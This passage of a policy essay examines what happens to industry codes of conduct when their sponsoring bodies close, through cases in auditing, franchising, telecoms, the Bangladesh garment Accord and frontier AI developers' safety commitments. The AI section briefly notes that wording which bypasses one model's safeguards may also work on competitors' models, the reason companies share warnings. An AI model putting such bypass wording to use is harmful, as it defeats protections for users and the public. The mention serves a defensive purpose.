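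A regulator can also make following a code a condition of a licence. The regulator controls the condition, but the code's owner still controls the text unless the condition specifies a particular version. A condition that requires storage companies to follow the code's rules can outlast the body that runs the code, but a requirement to be a member of that body can't be met once it closes. If the complaints panel is a separate company with its own income, it can keep hearing cases after the closure, and the licence gives companies a reason to keep paying for it.

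Making public money conditional on signing a code can have much the same effect as requiring a licence. According to Terry, many Australian solar retailers considered it critical to sign the Clean Energy Council's code because access to government financial incentives generally depended on it. This gave a private council considerable power over who could compete. When the ACCC authorised the code in 2020, it required an independent appeal for retailers whose applications the council had rejected.

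The government can also replace a voluntary code with a mandatory one. In Australia, the Governor-General makes such codes as regulations, on ministers' advice, and Parliament can veto them. The voluntary code ends, although the new one may borrow much of its content. The new rules may also cover less than the old code. When the Individual Reference Services Group closed in the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covered less than the group's code had.

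### The end of the Public Oversight Board

American auditing is an example of direct adoption. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, set up a section in 1977 for firms that audited public companies. By 2001 it had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies. Other accountants reviewed each firm's quality controls every three years. A five-member Public Oversight Board oversaw these reviews and, from 2001, the group that wrote the auditing standards.

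The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) says that the board's independence was assured because it appointed its own members and set its own budget, but its money came from accounting firms' dues. In December 1999 the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, asked the board to check whether firms were following the rules on independence from their clients. Two weeks after the board agreed, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations. In May 2000 the SEC Practice Section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) refused to pay for the board's reviews.

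The five largest firms then agreed with the SEC on more limited reviews. The board asked them for documents in July 2001 and was still waiting in mid-January 2002. By then the energy company Enron had collapsed, and critics were questioning the work of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. On 17 January the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private regulator for the profession. He had discussed the plan with the accountants but not with the board.

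Three days later the board voted unanimously to dissolve itself. It thought that continuing to appear to oversee the profession could mislead the public, and it compared itself to an auditor who resigns because the work has become impossible. The board could easily have gone dormant instead, while its name still reassured investors much as the Comics Code's seal reassured parents.

Bowsher (2002), the board's chairman, told Pitt that the board would close by 31 March. According to the board's resolution, this left time to hand over unfinished work. In the end it stayed open until 1 May. Its staff then kept working under an agreement with the AICPA's section, which had promised to continue the peer reviews. The SEC planned to complete the independence reviews itself. Somebody was therefore still responsible for most of the checking, but the independent board that had supervised it had closed,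 and its former staff depended on an agreement with the organisation they had overseen.

### Interim standards that outlasted their name

Before it closed, the board asked Congress to create a new regulator and fund it through fees on public companies, so that accountants could not withhold its money. Later in 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is formally a non-profit corporation, but under *15 USC 7211* only an Act of Congress can dissolve it, so it cannot vote to dissolve itself as its predecessor did. The Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog Board to Set Audit Rules* reported that the PCAOB would finance itself through levies on public companies and mutual funds.

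The new board started from existing standards. In a release of 18 April 2003, reprinted in AICPA (2004), it set interim standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence. For auditing, it adopted the AICPA's standards as they existed on 16 April. The SEC approved the interim rules on 25 April, almost a year after the old board had closed.

During that year there was a gap in independent oversight, but the AICPA still existed and auditors went on using its standards. The profession had separated the writing of its rules from the supervision of the people who wrote them, so losing the supervisor left the rules intact. If the AICPA had closed as well, the PCAOB would have inherited standards that nobody had maintained for months.

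After April 2003 the AICPA could no longer change the rules for audits of public companies. The PCAOB amends them, subject to the SEC's approval. In November 2003 it proposed wording to make clear that the old standards applied only "to the extent not superseded or amended by the Board", according to a later SEC order. The PCAOB did not acquire every right to the text it had adopted. The AICPA's consent made online publication possible, according to the PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site*. Without that consent, auditors would have had to get the text of some of their legal obligations from a private association.

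The Federal Register (2004) describes the adoption as "initial" and "transitional", but the transition was slow. The PCAOB's *Pre-Reorganized Auditing Standards and Interpretations* lists the board's own standards up to No. 18, on matters such as audit planning and related parties, alongside interim standards that remained from 2003. Louis reports in *PCAOB Project to Update Auditing Standards* that the board had updated or replaced some of the interim standards but that many were still substantially unchanged. Her article, written for a company that trains accountants, is undated, so we can't tell from it how many years they lasted.

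### Twenty-one months without a franchising code

Long after Australia's voluntary franchising code failed, the government replaced it with a mandatory one. A franchisor lets other businesses, its franchisees, operate under its brand for a fee. The voluntary code required franchisors to give prospective franchisees a disclosure document and a cooling-off period, and offered mediation. As Terry's account showed, about a third of franchisors never joined.

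In September 1996 the council that ran the franchising code had about 450 franchise systems on its register, with some 17,000 franchisees. According to *Fair trading* (1996), the transcript of an Australian House of Representatives committee hearing, franchisors paid between A$250 and A$2,000 a year, plus A$15 for each franchisee, which brought in about A$300,000. The government had budgeted A$648,000 for 1996–97 and nothing after that.

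The council's former chairman, Robert Gardini, later told the committee that the council needed between A$700,000 and A$1 million a year to operate adequately (Australian House of Representatives, 1997). With 450 systems on the register, the average payment would have had to rise from about A$670 to between A$1,560 and A$2,220. The main franchise association refused to accept higher fees, saying that retailers were struggling and had no more money.

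Doubts about the council's survival also made it harder to recruit members. Gardini said that franchisors who refused to join often gave the reason that the council was "not always going to be around". In the participation condition, a firm compares this year's fee with this year's benefit. But a company that must prepare documents and train staff before it benefits will also consider whether the code will exist in three years. A body can therefore lose members simply by announcing a funding crisis.

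The council had few ways to discipline its members. It could remove a franchisor from its register, but it would not publish the name because it feared a defamation suit, and it kept about A$200,000 in reserve to defend itself. When it started to audit disclosure documents, one large franchisor withdrew from the code. Compliance was poor even while the council was operating. An audit of 150 documents found that only three complied fully and about 30% broadly complied.

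Australian law makes directors liable if they let a company take on debts when it is likely to be insolvent. The council's lawyers warned that the funding for 1997–98 was too uncertain to rely on. Gardini resigned on 5 December 1996 and the council closed on 30 December, nearly four years after the code began, though Terry gives three years. Gardini recalled that the government had paid only about A$250,000 of the year's grant.

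Gardini blamed the government for the collapse. The Minister for Workplace Relations and Small Business' *Trade Practices (Industry Codes – Franchising) Regulations 1998* (1998), an explanatory statement for the new code, instead emphasises the lack of sanctions and franchisors' lack of commitment. Both had reasons to blame the other side, but their explanations are compatible. The collapse happened because the government withdrew public money and the industry would not replace it.

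A private handover might have avoided the interval. The franchise association offered to administer the code, but Gardini argued that an association that depends on its members' subscriptions would find it hard to police them. The council's lawyers also advised that the council could not lawfully accept the offer under the code and its own constitution. The council had about 70 investigations under way.

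In March 1997 Gardini, the council's former chairman, told the committee that he very much doubted whether franchisors were still giving new franchisees disclosure documents or a cooling-off period. He said that franchisees with serious problems were still contacting him, and that some were paying high legal fees. But he admitted that it was very hard to say what was happening, and he had an interest in showing that the council had mattered.

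The committee recommended legislation in May 1997, and the government promised a mandatory code that September. A new advisory council of franchisors, franchisees and industry advisers helped prepare it, and two drafts drew more than 130 submissions. A few clauses took effect on 1 July 1998 and the rest on 1 October, 21 months after the old council closed.

The mandatory code kept the main protections of the voluntary one. Franchisors had to provide a disclosure document at least 14 days before an agreement and allow a seven-day cooling-off period. But they could no longer avoid these obligations by resigning, and both the ACCC and franchisees could take them to court. The risk of being sued should also have made mediation more useful. The old council had arranged only 10 to 15 mediations, partly because lawyers told franchisors that they couldn't be sued and so had no reason to negotiate.

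The government has remade the franchising code twice. The Minister for Small Business' *Explanatory Statement, Competition and Consumer (Industry Codes—Franchising) Regulation 2014* (2014) accompanied the first new version, and the Commonwealth of Australia's *Competition and Consumer (Industry Codes—Franchising) Regulations 2024* (2024) contain the second. The second began to apply on 1 April 2025, when the industry's main association was in a "parlous" financial state, according to Inside Retail's *Franchising faces uncertain future as new code raises costs risks for retailers* (2025). The code had ended in 1996 for lack of money, but by 2025 it no longer depended on an industry body's finances.

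### Registered codes for telecoms and internet companies

Australia leaves more of the drafting of telecoms and internet codes to industry. A body representing part of the telecoms industry can draft a code, invite comments from companies and submit it to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) for registration (Lee, 2025, *Engaging Industry in Co-Regulatory Rule-Making*). The Online Safety Act 2021 has a similar procedure for online services codes, with the eSafety Commissioner as the regulator.

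Australia's telecoms consumer code stayed in force while the industry association and the regulator, ACMA, disagreed about a revision. Communications Alliance, which renamed itself the Australian Telecommunications Alliance in 2025, had written the fourth edition in 2019 and proposed a fifth. In October 2025 ACMA refused to register the fifth edition because it would not protect customers adequately, and gave the association 30 days to revise it. The association submitted a new draft in November. If ACMA found that draft inadequate too, it could write a binding industry standard itself.

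If an association closed, another body could propose the next edition, because the law gives the drafting role to bodies that represent part of the industry, not to one named association. But registration preserves only the duties written in the code. If a code sent complaints to the association's own panel, ACMA's power to enforce the code would not by itself replace that panel.

A registered code can also bind companies that have never signed it or joined the association. A telecoms code with no signatories, of the kind Galexia found, could therefore still bind the industry once ACMA had registered it.

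Governments may still choose to rely less on codes written by industry. In November 2024 the Australian government announced a statutory duty of care for digital platforms, and Lee thinks this may reduce the role of industry codes online. Online companies would then have a general legal duty, so a code's survival would matter less to their customers.

### Old rules, lost knowledge and missing consent

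State adoption can leave an industry with outdated rules, as the interim auditing standards suggest. A regulator that inherits a complete set of rules can put off replacing them, particularly when it also has firms to inspect. Australian franchising had nearly the opposite problem. An official review found that frequent reviews and changes had contributed to uncertainty, and it recommended a review every five years, according to Franchise New Zealand's *Final report recommends licensing of franchisors in Australia*. Scandals at several large franchise companies had led to a parliamentary inquiry in 2018 and then to further changes. Once a code is law, how often it is revised depends partly on political attention, so it may be amended several times in a few years or not at all for a decade.

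The loss of industry knowledge seems easier to limit. Lee notes that companies are often allowed to write rules because they know more than regulators about their own operations and what a rule will cost. A regulator can still consult them. The PCAOB planned an advisory panel when it took over the auditing standards, and the SEC (2003) published proposed rules on such groups later that year. The AICPA said that it looked forward to helping with new standards. The PCAOB could now reject its advice, which was much of the reason for the change, since investors had complained that the profession was too insular.

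A code written by industry may not draw on knowledge from across that industry. Lee interviewed telecoms companies subject to the 2019 consumer code and found that most companies bound by it had not helped write it. The largest companies and a range of other large and medium-sized ones took part and pooled a significant amount of information, but many small companies faced barriers to participation. Lee suggests that governments should give associations the power to write such codes mainly in industries with fairly few companies, most of them medium-sized or large.

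The problem of consent is more serious when a code becomes compulsory. A small company may be bound by a text that its larger competitors wrote, possibly at a cost that only they can easily afford. Before signing a voluntary code, a company can at least decide whether the benefits are worth the cost. A state that adopts a code for everyone ought to check the text as carefully as it would a new regulation, even if most of the industry already follows the code.

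Companies' consent to a code matters less when the code protects people from the companies that refuse to sign it. The ACCC recommended a mandatory code for Australia's dairy industry partly because milk processors could ignore the voluntary one, and the government's code took effect in January 2020. Processors had more bargaining power than farmers, so a code they could leave would have given farmers little protection in a serious dispute.

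Australia's voluntary code with legal force is a compromise. According to Terry, the country had only one in 2022, for supermarkets and their suppliers. A 2018 review had advised against making it mandatory because the three largest retailers, with about 75% of the market, had signed, and because a mandatory code might have lost its private arbitration system for constitutional reasons. The ACCC disagreed because suppliers could not fully rely on a code that supermarkets were free to leave.

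## What still binds a company after the body is gone

A code that a state has adopted no longer depends on the industry that wrote it. Most codes are never adopted, but a company can still owe duties under a code after the sponsoring body closes if it promised in a contract or told customers that it would follow it. These duties are worth little unless somebody has the right, the money and a reason to enforce them.

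### Who can sue over a broken code

A voluntary code can create several contracts at once. Morrison's *When Voluntary is not really Voluntary*, a paper on Canadian law researched in the 1990s, describes contracts between an association and its members, between a company and its customers, and between a company and its suppliers. When the association closes, only its own contracts lose a party.

Those contracts can give an association real power while it exists. In a Nova Scotia case that Morrison describes, Ripley, a member of the Investment Dealers' Association, had broken its standards but argued that its sanctions violated his constitutional rights. The appeal court ruled that he could not invoke the constitution when accused of breaking the contract, because he had accepted the benefits of an agreement that kept the government out of his profession. The association's power ends when it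 dissolves. A liquidator, who settles a closing organisation's affairs, might collect an unpaid fine but would have no reason to look for new breaches.

Some associations have no legal existence beyond a loose agreement among companies. Morrison notes that the contract is then between the signatories, so one company could sue another even after the staff who ran the code had left. A company would rarely want to, because it would pay the lawyers while all its competitors shared the benefit.

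Customers have a better motive to sue. Morrison relies on *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co.*, an 1893 English case which established that a company must honour an offer it makes to the public once somebody accepts it. He argues that a shop breaks a contract with its customers when it claims to follow a code and then doesn't, particularly if they paid extra because of the code. In a 1979 case, an Ontario court held a manufacturer of farm machinery liable for promises in its brochure, although the customer had bought the machine from a distributor. A customer may therefore be able to sue the company that made a promise even if they bought the product from someone else.

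| Contract between | Who can enforce the code | Effect of the body's closure | What else can end the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body and a member | The body | Nobody can enforce it for future conduct | The member resigns |
| The signatories | Any signatory | None, unless the terms rely on the body | The agreement expires |
| A company and a customer | The customer | None, unless the terms rely on the body | The customer's contract ends |
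| A company and a supplier | The company | None, unless the terms rely on the body | The supply contract ends |

In the storage example, a customer whose furniture was auctioned without an inventory could argue that "we follow the Storage Code" was part of the deal. Morrison seems too confident that this argument would succeed. A court might find the line too vague to count as a promise, or decide the customer had never noticed it. A customer whose rental agreement requires an inventory before any auction would have a much easier case.

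Even a customer with a good case may not bring it, because, as Morrison admits, the fees and effort can exceed the loss even in a small-claims court. He hopes that class actions will solve this, since a lawyer who stands to earn a large share of the damages has a reason to watch for breaches. When he wrote, only three Canadian provinces allowed them. This monitoring also works only where a breach costs customers money, and it would be hard to put a figure on what a reader lost by buying an unreviewed comic.

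A company can also write a code into its supply contracts. The clothing company Gap reserved the right to drop Latin American suppliers that broke its labour code, and it did not need an association to do so. However, if Gap chose not to use that right, the workers protected by the code could not use it themselves.

### The unions' contract with fashion brands

The Bangladesh Accord is the strongest example of a code as a contract, because it gave legal rights to organisations that wanted to use them. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza garment factory in Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. The following month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord, an agreement on fire and building safety. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global unions and eight Bangladeshi unions. The Bangladesh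 Accord (2013) committed them to a five-year safety programme.

Brands chose whether to sign the Accord, but those that signed had to make their suppliers accept inspections. The duties depended on the size of a supplier's business with the brand, according to Levine and Ambast's *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2020). Factories that together made at least 65% of a brand's Bangladeshi output had to accept inspections and repairs. The most important of these, together making at least 30%, also had to accept fire safety training. Factories with only occasional orders needed a limited initial inspection. Each brand had to require its factories to make the repairs the Accord's safety inspector identified, and to agree commercial terms that let them afford the work.

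A seven-member steering committee ran the programme. The unions chose three members and the companies three, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee had to decide any dispute by majority vote within 21 days. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration, in which private judges give a final ruling. Courts in the losing signatory's home country could enforce that ruling.

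The arbitration clause had serious gaps. Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, pointed out that it did not name a governing law, a legal seat for the arbitration or a set of arbitration rules. It referred instead to a model law that the United Nations wrote for countries to adopt, not as rules for a single case. If a brand refused to take part, it would be unclear which court could order it to. Alford supported the agreement and guessed that the parties would resolve these problems.

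### How the arbitrations reached a settlement

The two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, began arbitration against one brand in July 2016 and another in October. They alleged that both brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time and had not negotiated terms under which suppliers could pay for the repairs. The unions wanted the brands to set aside money for repairs at hundreds of factories and to pay workers extra for working in dangerous buildings. The brands denied breaking the agreement.

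The brands first argued that the unions had no right to arbitration yet. The steering committee had investigated both complaints, but its union and company members split three to three on whether the complaints had merit. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration*, the ILO's representative repeatedly declined to vote. The agreement allowed an appeal only from a committee "decision", and the brands said a tied vote was not one.

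The tribunal rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). On the brands' reading, a union representative could have opened the way to arbitration by switching sides and voting against the unions' own complaint. The tribunal did not believe that the signatories intended this, or that they meant to give a party that lost the vote better access to arbitration than one that tied. It also refused to require a detailed written decision, because the committee had only 21 days and the agreement did not call for one.

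The ruling helps when a committee cannot agree, but only partly when the committee no longer exists. The tribunal stressed that the committee had investigated, met the brands and discussed what it found. A dissolved committee could do none of this, so a brand could argue that the first step had never taken place. The unions could reply that the signatories had not intended to make arbitration impossible, but a tribunal would have to make a new ruling. The signatories could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence that let a complainant go to arbitration if, for any reason, the committee had not decided within 21 days.

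The gaps Alford had found caused trouble, but the brands helped to fill them. Each side had named an arbitrator, and they could not agree on a third. Both brands said the clause was deficient but accepted a standard set of United Nations arbitration rules for these disputes only. The parties then asked the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers such cases, to complete the tribunal. They never agreed whether Dutch or Bangladeshi law applied. A brand that wanted to delay could have exploited these gaps far more, especially if the organisation behind the agreement had been collapsing.

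The first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. Textile World's *Global Unions Reach $2.3 Million Bangladesh Accord Settlement With Multinational Brand* (2018) reports that the second settlement was worth $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions in supply chains. The repair money averages at most about $13,300 per factory. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* reports that the two settlements together covered well over 200 factories.

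The value of the first settlement is less clear. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) said the two brands had met all the terms of their settlements, including paying more than $2.3 million towards repairs. If that figure covers only repairs, the first brand must have paid more than $300,000, but the union may have repeated the total from January.

The public never learned which brands had paid. The brands wanted to keep the whole case secret, while the unions wanted to publish nearly everything. The tribunal allowed publication of basic facts and edited documents but kept the brands' names secret, partly because the agreement itself kept links between particular brands and factories confidential. Customers therefore could not choose to avoid the two brands, and competitors could not use the case against them. The threat of a binding award, or the cost of fighting on,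 seems to have been enough to make both brands pay.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) shows that the parties had suspended both cases until 15 May 2018, after which either side could restart them. The original five-year agreement expired that month, but the cases formally closed only on 17 July, after the parties confirmed that both brands had kept their promises. The agreement's expiry therefore did not end the unions' claims, although no tribunal had to rule on that point.

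The unions could pursue the cases because they had signed the contract themselves and were separate from the office that ran the programme. The law firm Covington & Burling also helped them for free. Storage customers would have nothing comparable if the code's only contract were with a council that had run out of money. Even in Bangladesh, the people most at risk depended on others to act for them. Alford thought that the clause covered only breaches of the agreement, not disputes over injuries to outsiders such as workers.

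### Renewing the contract and replacing the inspectors

A five-year contract stops protecting factory workers when it expires, but their buildings still need inspecting, so the brands and unions have had to renew their agreement several times. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, but only a little over 190 signed the next version in 2018. A later version took effect on 1 September 2021 with 77 brands, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*. More than 175 signed within a year, so most of the drop was probably due to brands signing late. Still, at each renewal a brand could leave without breaking its contract.

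The 2018 Bangladesh Accord repaired the 2013 agreement's arbitration clause by putting the seat in The Hague, naming the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator, and adopting both the United Nations rules and Dutch law. The *2018 accord full text* also kept the old agreement's governance structures, regulations and policies in force unless the steering committee revised them or the new text provided otherwise. The brands accepted this continuity clause only by signing the new contract, so it would not have helped if the 2013 agreement had expired without a replacement.

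The inspections also passed to a new organisation. In May 2019 the steering committee agreed with Bangladesh's garment manufacturers to create the national RMG Sustainability Council (RMG stands for "ready-made garment"), and Bangladesh's highest court accepted the deal. Just Style reported that the Accord's office could keep working in the country for 281 working days while the council prepared to take over. The council was set up in June 2020 and still runs the inspections, safety training and complaints system.

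The brands owe their duties to the unions under a contract, while a separate council inspects the factories. The brands would therefore still be bound by the contract if the council closed. The inspectors would also remain if the contract expired. However, garment manufacturers helped create the council, so the factories' own industry now has a part in how they are inspected.

Since November 2023 a framework agreement has covered all participating countries, with a separate addendum for each. The International Accord describes both the framework and the Bangladesh addendum as legally binding. IndustriALL said that the new agreement would renew automatically after three years without negotiations, which should keep it from lapsing if nobody acts. But the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* says that brands and unions are preparing to negotiate an extension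 of the Bangladesh agreement beyond 31 December 2026. The framework's automatic renewal apparently has not settled what will happen in Bangladesh, where the Accord began. About 300 brands had signed the framework by September 2026, but hundreds of factories in Bangladesh had still not finished their repairs.

### Claims that are no longer true

A company that has no contract binding it to a code may still tell the public that it follows the code. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC can enforce that ban against most companies whether or not the body behind the code still exists.

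The FTC first has to identify a claim, which a company can make openly or by implication. "We follow the Storage Code" openly claims that the company keeps the code's rules. It may also imply that somebody checks, or that customers can take a complaint to the council. The FTC then asks whether the claim is likely to mislead customers who read it reasonably. The claim would clearly mislead them if the company had cut its notice period from sixty days to ten. Even if the company still gives sixty days' notice, the claim might mislead customers who would take it to mean that the council was still operating.

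The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers do. This would have been hard to show for the Comics Code's seal, which buyers seem to have barely noticed by 2010. It would be easier to show for a privacy policy that sends customers to a closed complaints service, because they may waste time on it or give up. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so forgetting to update a web page is a poor defence.

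Customers cannot sue under Section 5, but they can sue under similar laws in many American states. Morrison thinks that in Canada, a customer misled about a code may do better under a provincial consumer protection law than under contract law, because consumer protection laws often require less evidence. British Columbia's law did not require the customer to have a contract with the company or to prove that the company intended to deceive.

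A company can usually end its exposure for future conduct by withdrawing the claim and telling existing customers. If it deletes the claim from its website without telling them, people who signed up earlier may keep relying on it. Withdrawal does not excuse claims that were false when the company made them or cancel promises in contracts that are still running.

The law on deception protects people from false claims about following a code more than it protects the code itself. The FTC can stop a storage company from falsely claiming to give sixty days' notice, but it cannot use that claim to make the company give such notice forever. A cautious company may respond by promising less, as some advertisers did when they kept using GARM's categories but stopped mentioning them.

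### Duties that continue after a company leaves

A survival clause states that certain duties continue after a company leaves a code or the agreement ends. It is most useful when a company has received something it cannot simply hand back, such as customers' personal data.

Under the EU–US Privacy Shield, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they publicly committed to a set of privacy principles. A company could leave the scheme at any time, but it then had to keep applying the principles to the data it had received as a participant for as long as it kept that data, protect the data by another approved method, or return or delete it.

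The EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU-US Privacy Shield in 2020, so companies could no longer rely on it to justify new transfers of personal data to the United States. The ruling covered Europe's decision to accept the scheme and did not address what each company had promised about data it already held. A company that broke that promise could still have deceived people, and the US Federal Trade Commission could act on a false claim in the United States whether or not the scheme was valid in Europe.

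The rule worked without a private council because a public agency could enforce it. Suppose the Storage Code had required companies to honour notice periods for two years after leaving, but the companies had promised this only to the council. When the council dissolved, the duty would remain, but nobody could enforce it. To prevent this, the council could have required companies to put the clause in their customers' contracts, or to make the same promise to a consumer group with enough money to sue.

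### When the monitor disappears

A company may also lose the body that certifies its compliance. If an EU privacy code lapses because its only monitor has lost accreditation under Article 41 of the data protection law, companies can no longer use the code as a credential, but they must still obey the law.

American children's privacy law has a similar structure. The FTC approves private programmes, and a company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule on collecting data from children. If the programme leaves, the company loses that advantage and has to join another programme or comply with the rule directly. In both systems a law underlies the private code, so companies that lose their monitor lose a benefit but still have most of their duties.

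No such law backs the brands' promises in the Bangladesh agreement, and those promises depend more heavily on the inspectors. Under the 2013 text, a brand had to make its factories carry out the repairs that the safety inspector identified. If the inspections had stopped, the unions could still have enforced the existing repair plans through arbitration. But a crack that appeared in a column the following year would not have been in any plan, so the unions would have struggled to show that a brand had failed to get it repaired.

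## The bodies and documents behind AI developers' commitments

The unions in Bangladesh could take two brands to arbitration because they had a contract with them. Nobody outside the industry seems to have a comparable contract for the public safety commitments of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made most of their promises in short documents agreed with governments. They also cooperate through an association, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them are planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

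| Arrangement | Who controls the text | Who monitors companies | Who pays | How a company leaves | Provision for its own end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The forum, for its own guidance | Nobody, as far as its annual report shows | The industry | Not in its annual report | Not in its annual report |
| White House commitments (2023) | No continuing owner | Nobody appointed | Each company | No procedure | They last until similar regulation takes effect |
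| Seoul commitments (2024) | No continuing owner | Nobody appointed | Each company | No procedure | None |
| White House Accord (2026) | The president and six companies signed it; the companies are to work out standards | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a board committee | Each company | No known procedure | None known |
| Paris declaration (2026) | The signatories, with no secretariat | National authorities and outside evaluators | Not stated | No procedure | None |
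| Standards Authority (planned) | Presumably the authority | Undecided | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

When a company resigns from an association, it has to tell somebody, and its name comes off a list. There is nobody to resign to if it gives up a commitment made at a summit, so it can just stop doing what it promised, and outsiders may not find out for years.

### The Frontier Model Forum

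Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes it as an "industry-supported non-profit" and lists a board of six people, one from each founder and one each from Amazon and Meta. Most of the six work on policy or public affairs. The board has no members from outside these companies, unlike American auditing's Public Oversight Board, which chose its own members.

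A member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needs a documented safety record and a clear intention to contribute to the forum's work. The safety requirement could keep a careless company out, but the annual report does not explain how the forum would find out if a member became careless after joining, or whether it could expel one.

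The forum had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It does not publish its dues in the report. If the six companies on the board had split the 2025 revenue equally, each would have paid $500,000, and one departure would have raised the share to $600,000. A company that can afford to train frontier models is unlikely to leave over an extra $100,000, so the forum faces little danger of the chain of exits that can empty a poorer association.

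A fall in v, the value of membership to a company, is more dangerous. A lawsuit or political attack could make v negative, and the company would then want to leave even if membership cost nothing. GARM closed three days after X sued it.

Most of the forum's published work is guidance, in briefs and technical reports, on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, where to set risk thresholds, which safeguards to use and how to bring in outside assessors. Each company then writes its own safety framework. The annual report mentions no audits of members, complaints procedure or sanctions, so the forum's closure would remove little or no enforcement. The guidance could remain in use for years, as GARM's categories have, but nobody would be responsible for revising it as models changed.

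The forum's agreement on sharing information is more fragile. Member companies signed it in March 2025, and it covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company finds a way of wording requests that bypasses its model's safeguards, the same wording may work on competitors' models. An early warning could let all the companies fix the problem before many people exploit it.

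If the forum closed, the companies might still have to send one another these warnings, depending on the terms of the agreement, but they would need another secure channel and somebody to run it. A three-month gap would do little harm to a guidance document, but in that time attackers could heavily exploit a weakness that only one company knew about.

### How the AI Safety Fund changed hands

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which managed a research fund called the AI Safety Fund, announced that it was winding down. The forum then began to manage the fund directly.

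The fund was a $12 million project set up in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies supported it, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. In November 2025, five months after Meridian's announcement, the forum awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11. The forum does not give a date for the handover, but the interruption can't have been long.

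The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million. The forum's executive director says more than $10 million was allocated, and the difference may be other grants or costs. By either figure, less than $3 million of the original sum was left. The forum plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent problems, so the fund continued under its new manager, but probably with a tighter focus.

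This handover avoided most of the difficulties of transferring a code. The fund already had money, so the forum could start without raising any. The forum knew the fund well because the forum's founders had helped pay for it. Researchers depended on the fund, and those about to receive grants had little reason to object to a new administrator.

By contrast, a company that has promised to accept audits may well object to a new auditor or use the change to renegotiate. A grant also ends when the project does, so a successor knows roughly how much work it is taking on, but checking whether companies keep a promise has no natural end, and somebody has to pay for it every year. The fund's quick transfer is therefore poor evidence that the forum, or anyone else, could take over monitoring a commitment in five months.

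The transfer also made the fund less independent. One of its aims is to enable independent evaluations of frontier models, but researchers now apply to an organisation whose board consists of employees of the companies that make those models. Researchers whose results embarrass a member company may worry about their next application. The companies had supported the fund from the start, so the change is one of degree, but an outside administrator used to stand between them and the researchers.

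Some of the fund's finished work no longer needs an administrator. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a grant to develop a test of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research. Companies, regulators and academics can already use it. Nemesys Insights, another recipient, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether a model could help somebody make a bacterial weapon. When the forum published its report, these were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would reveal dangerous information. If the fund had closed in June 2025, it might have been unclear who should decide whether to publish them.

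### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from one group of AI companies in July 2023 and from another in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a later agreement. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models before release, protect the files that contain a trained model, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

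The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. This avoids the repeated renewals that the Bangladesh Accord needed, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether a new law covers enough. The Individual Reference Services Group and its critics disagreed about this, and AI companies could have the same argument over the American state laws that now require transparency plans, incident reports or, in Illinois, safety audits.

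The commitments also lost their sponsor when the administration changed in January 2025. The new White House replaced the old one's website, but the text survived in an official archive. The change did not require any company to withdraw its promise. No council closed either, because the earlier White House had brought the companies together and published what they agreed to without creating a council or appointing anybody to check on them.

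Outside researchers did some of the checking. In 2025 Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 commitments, using what each had made public about its conduct. Scores varied widely, but companies as a group did especially badly on protecting the files that contain their models. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have good security and prefer not to describe it. A monitor with access to the companies could have checked their security directly.

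One advantage of this kind of scoring is that it needs nobody's permission, so a university group can repeat it whether or not the White House still cares about the commitments. But it depends on companies continuing to publish, and a company that expects a poor score has a reason to publish less.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 companies made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The deadline let outsiders check whether a company had published a framework, but gave them no way to tell whether the company followed it.

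The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took up some of the work that followed. It held an event on frameworks at the French summit, and much of its guidance covers what they should contain. It thus helps maintain the ideas behind a promise that companies made to governments. If the forum closed, the promise would not change, but companies would have less help interpreting it, and their interpretations would probably diverge further.

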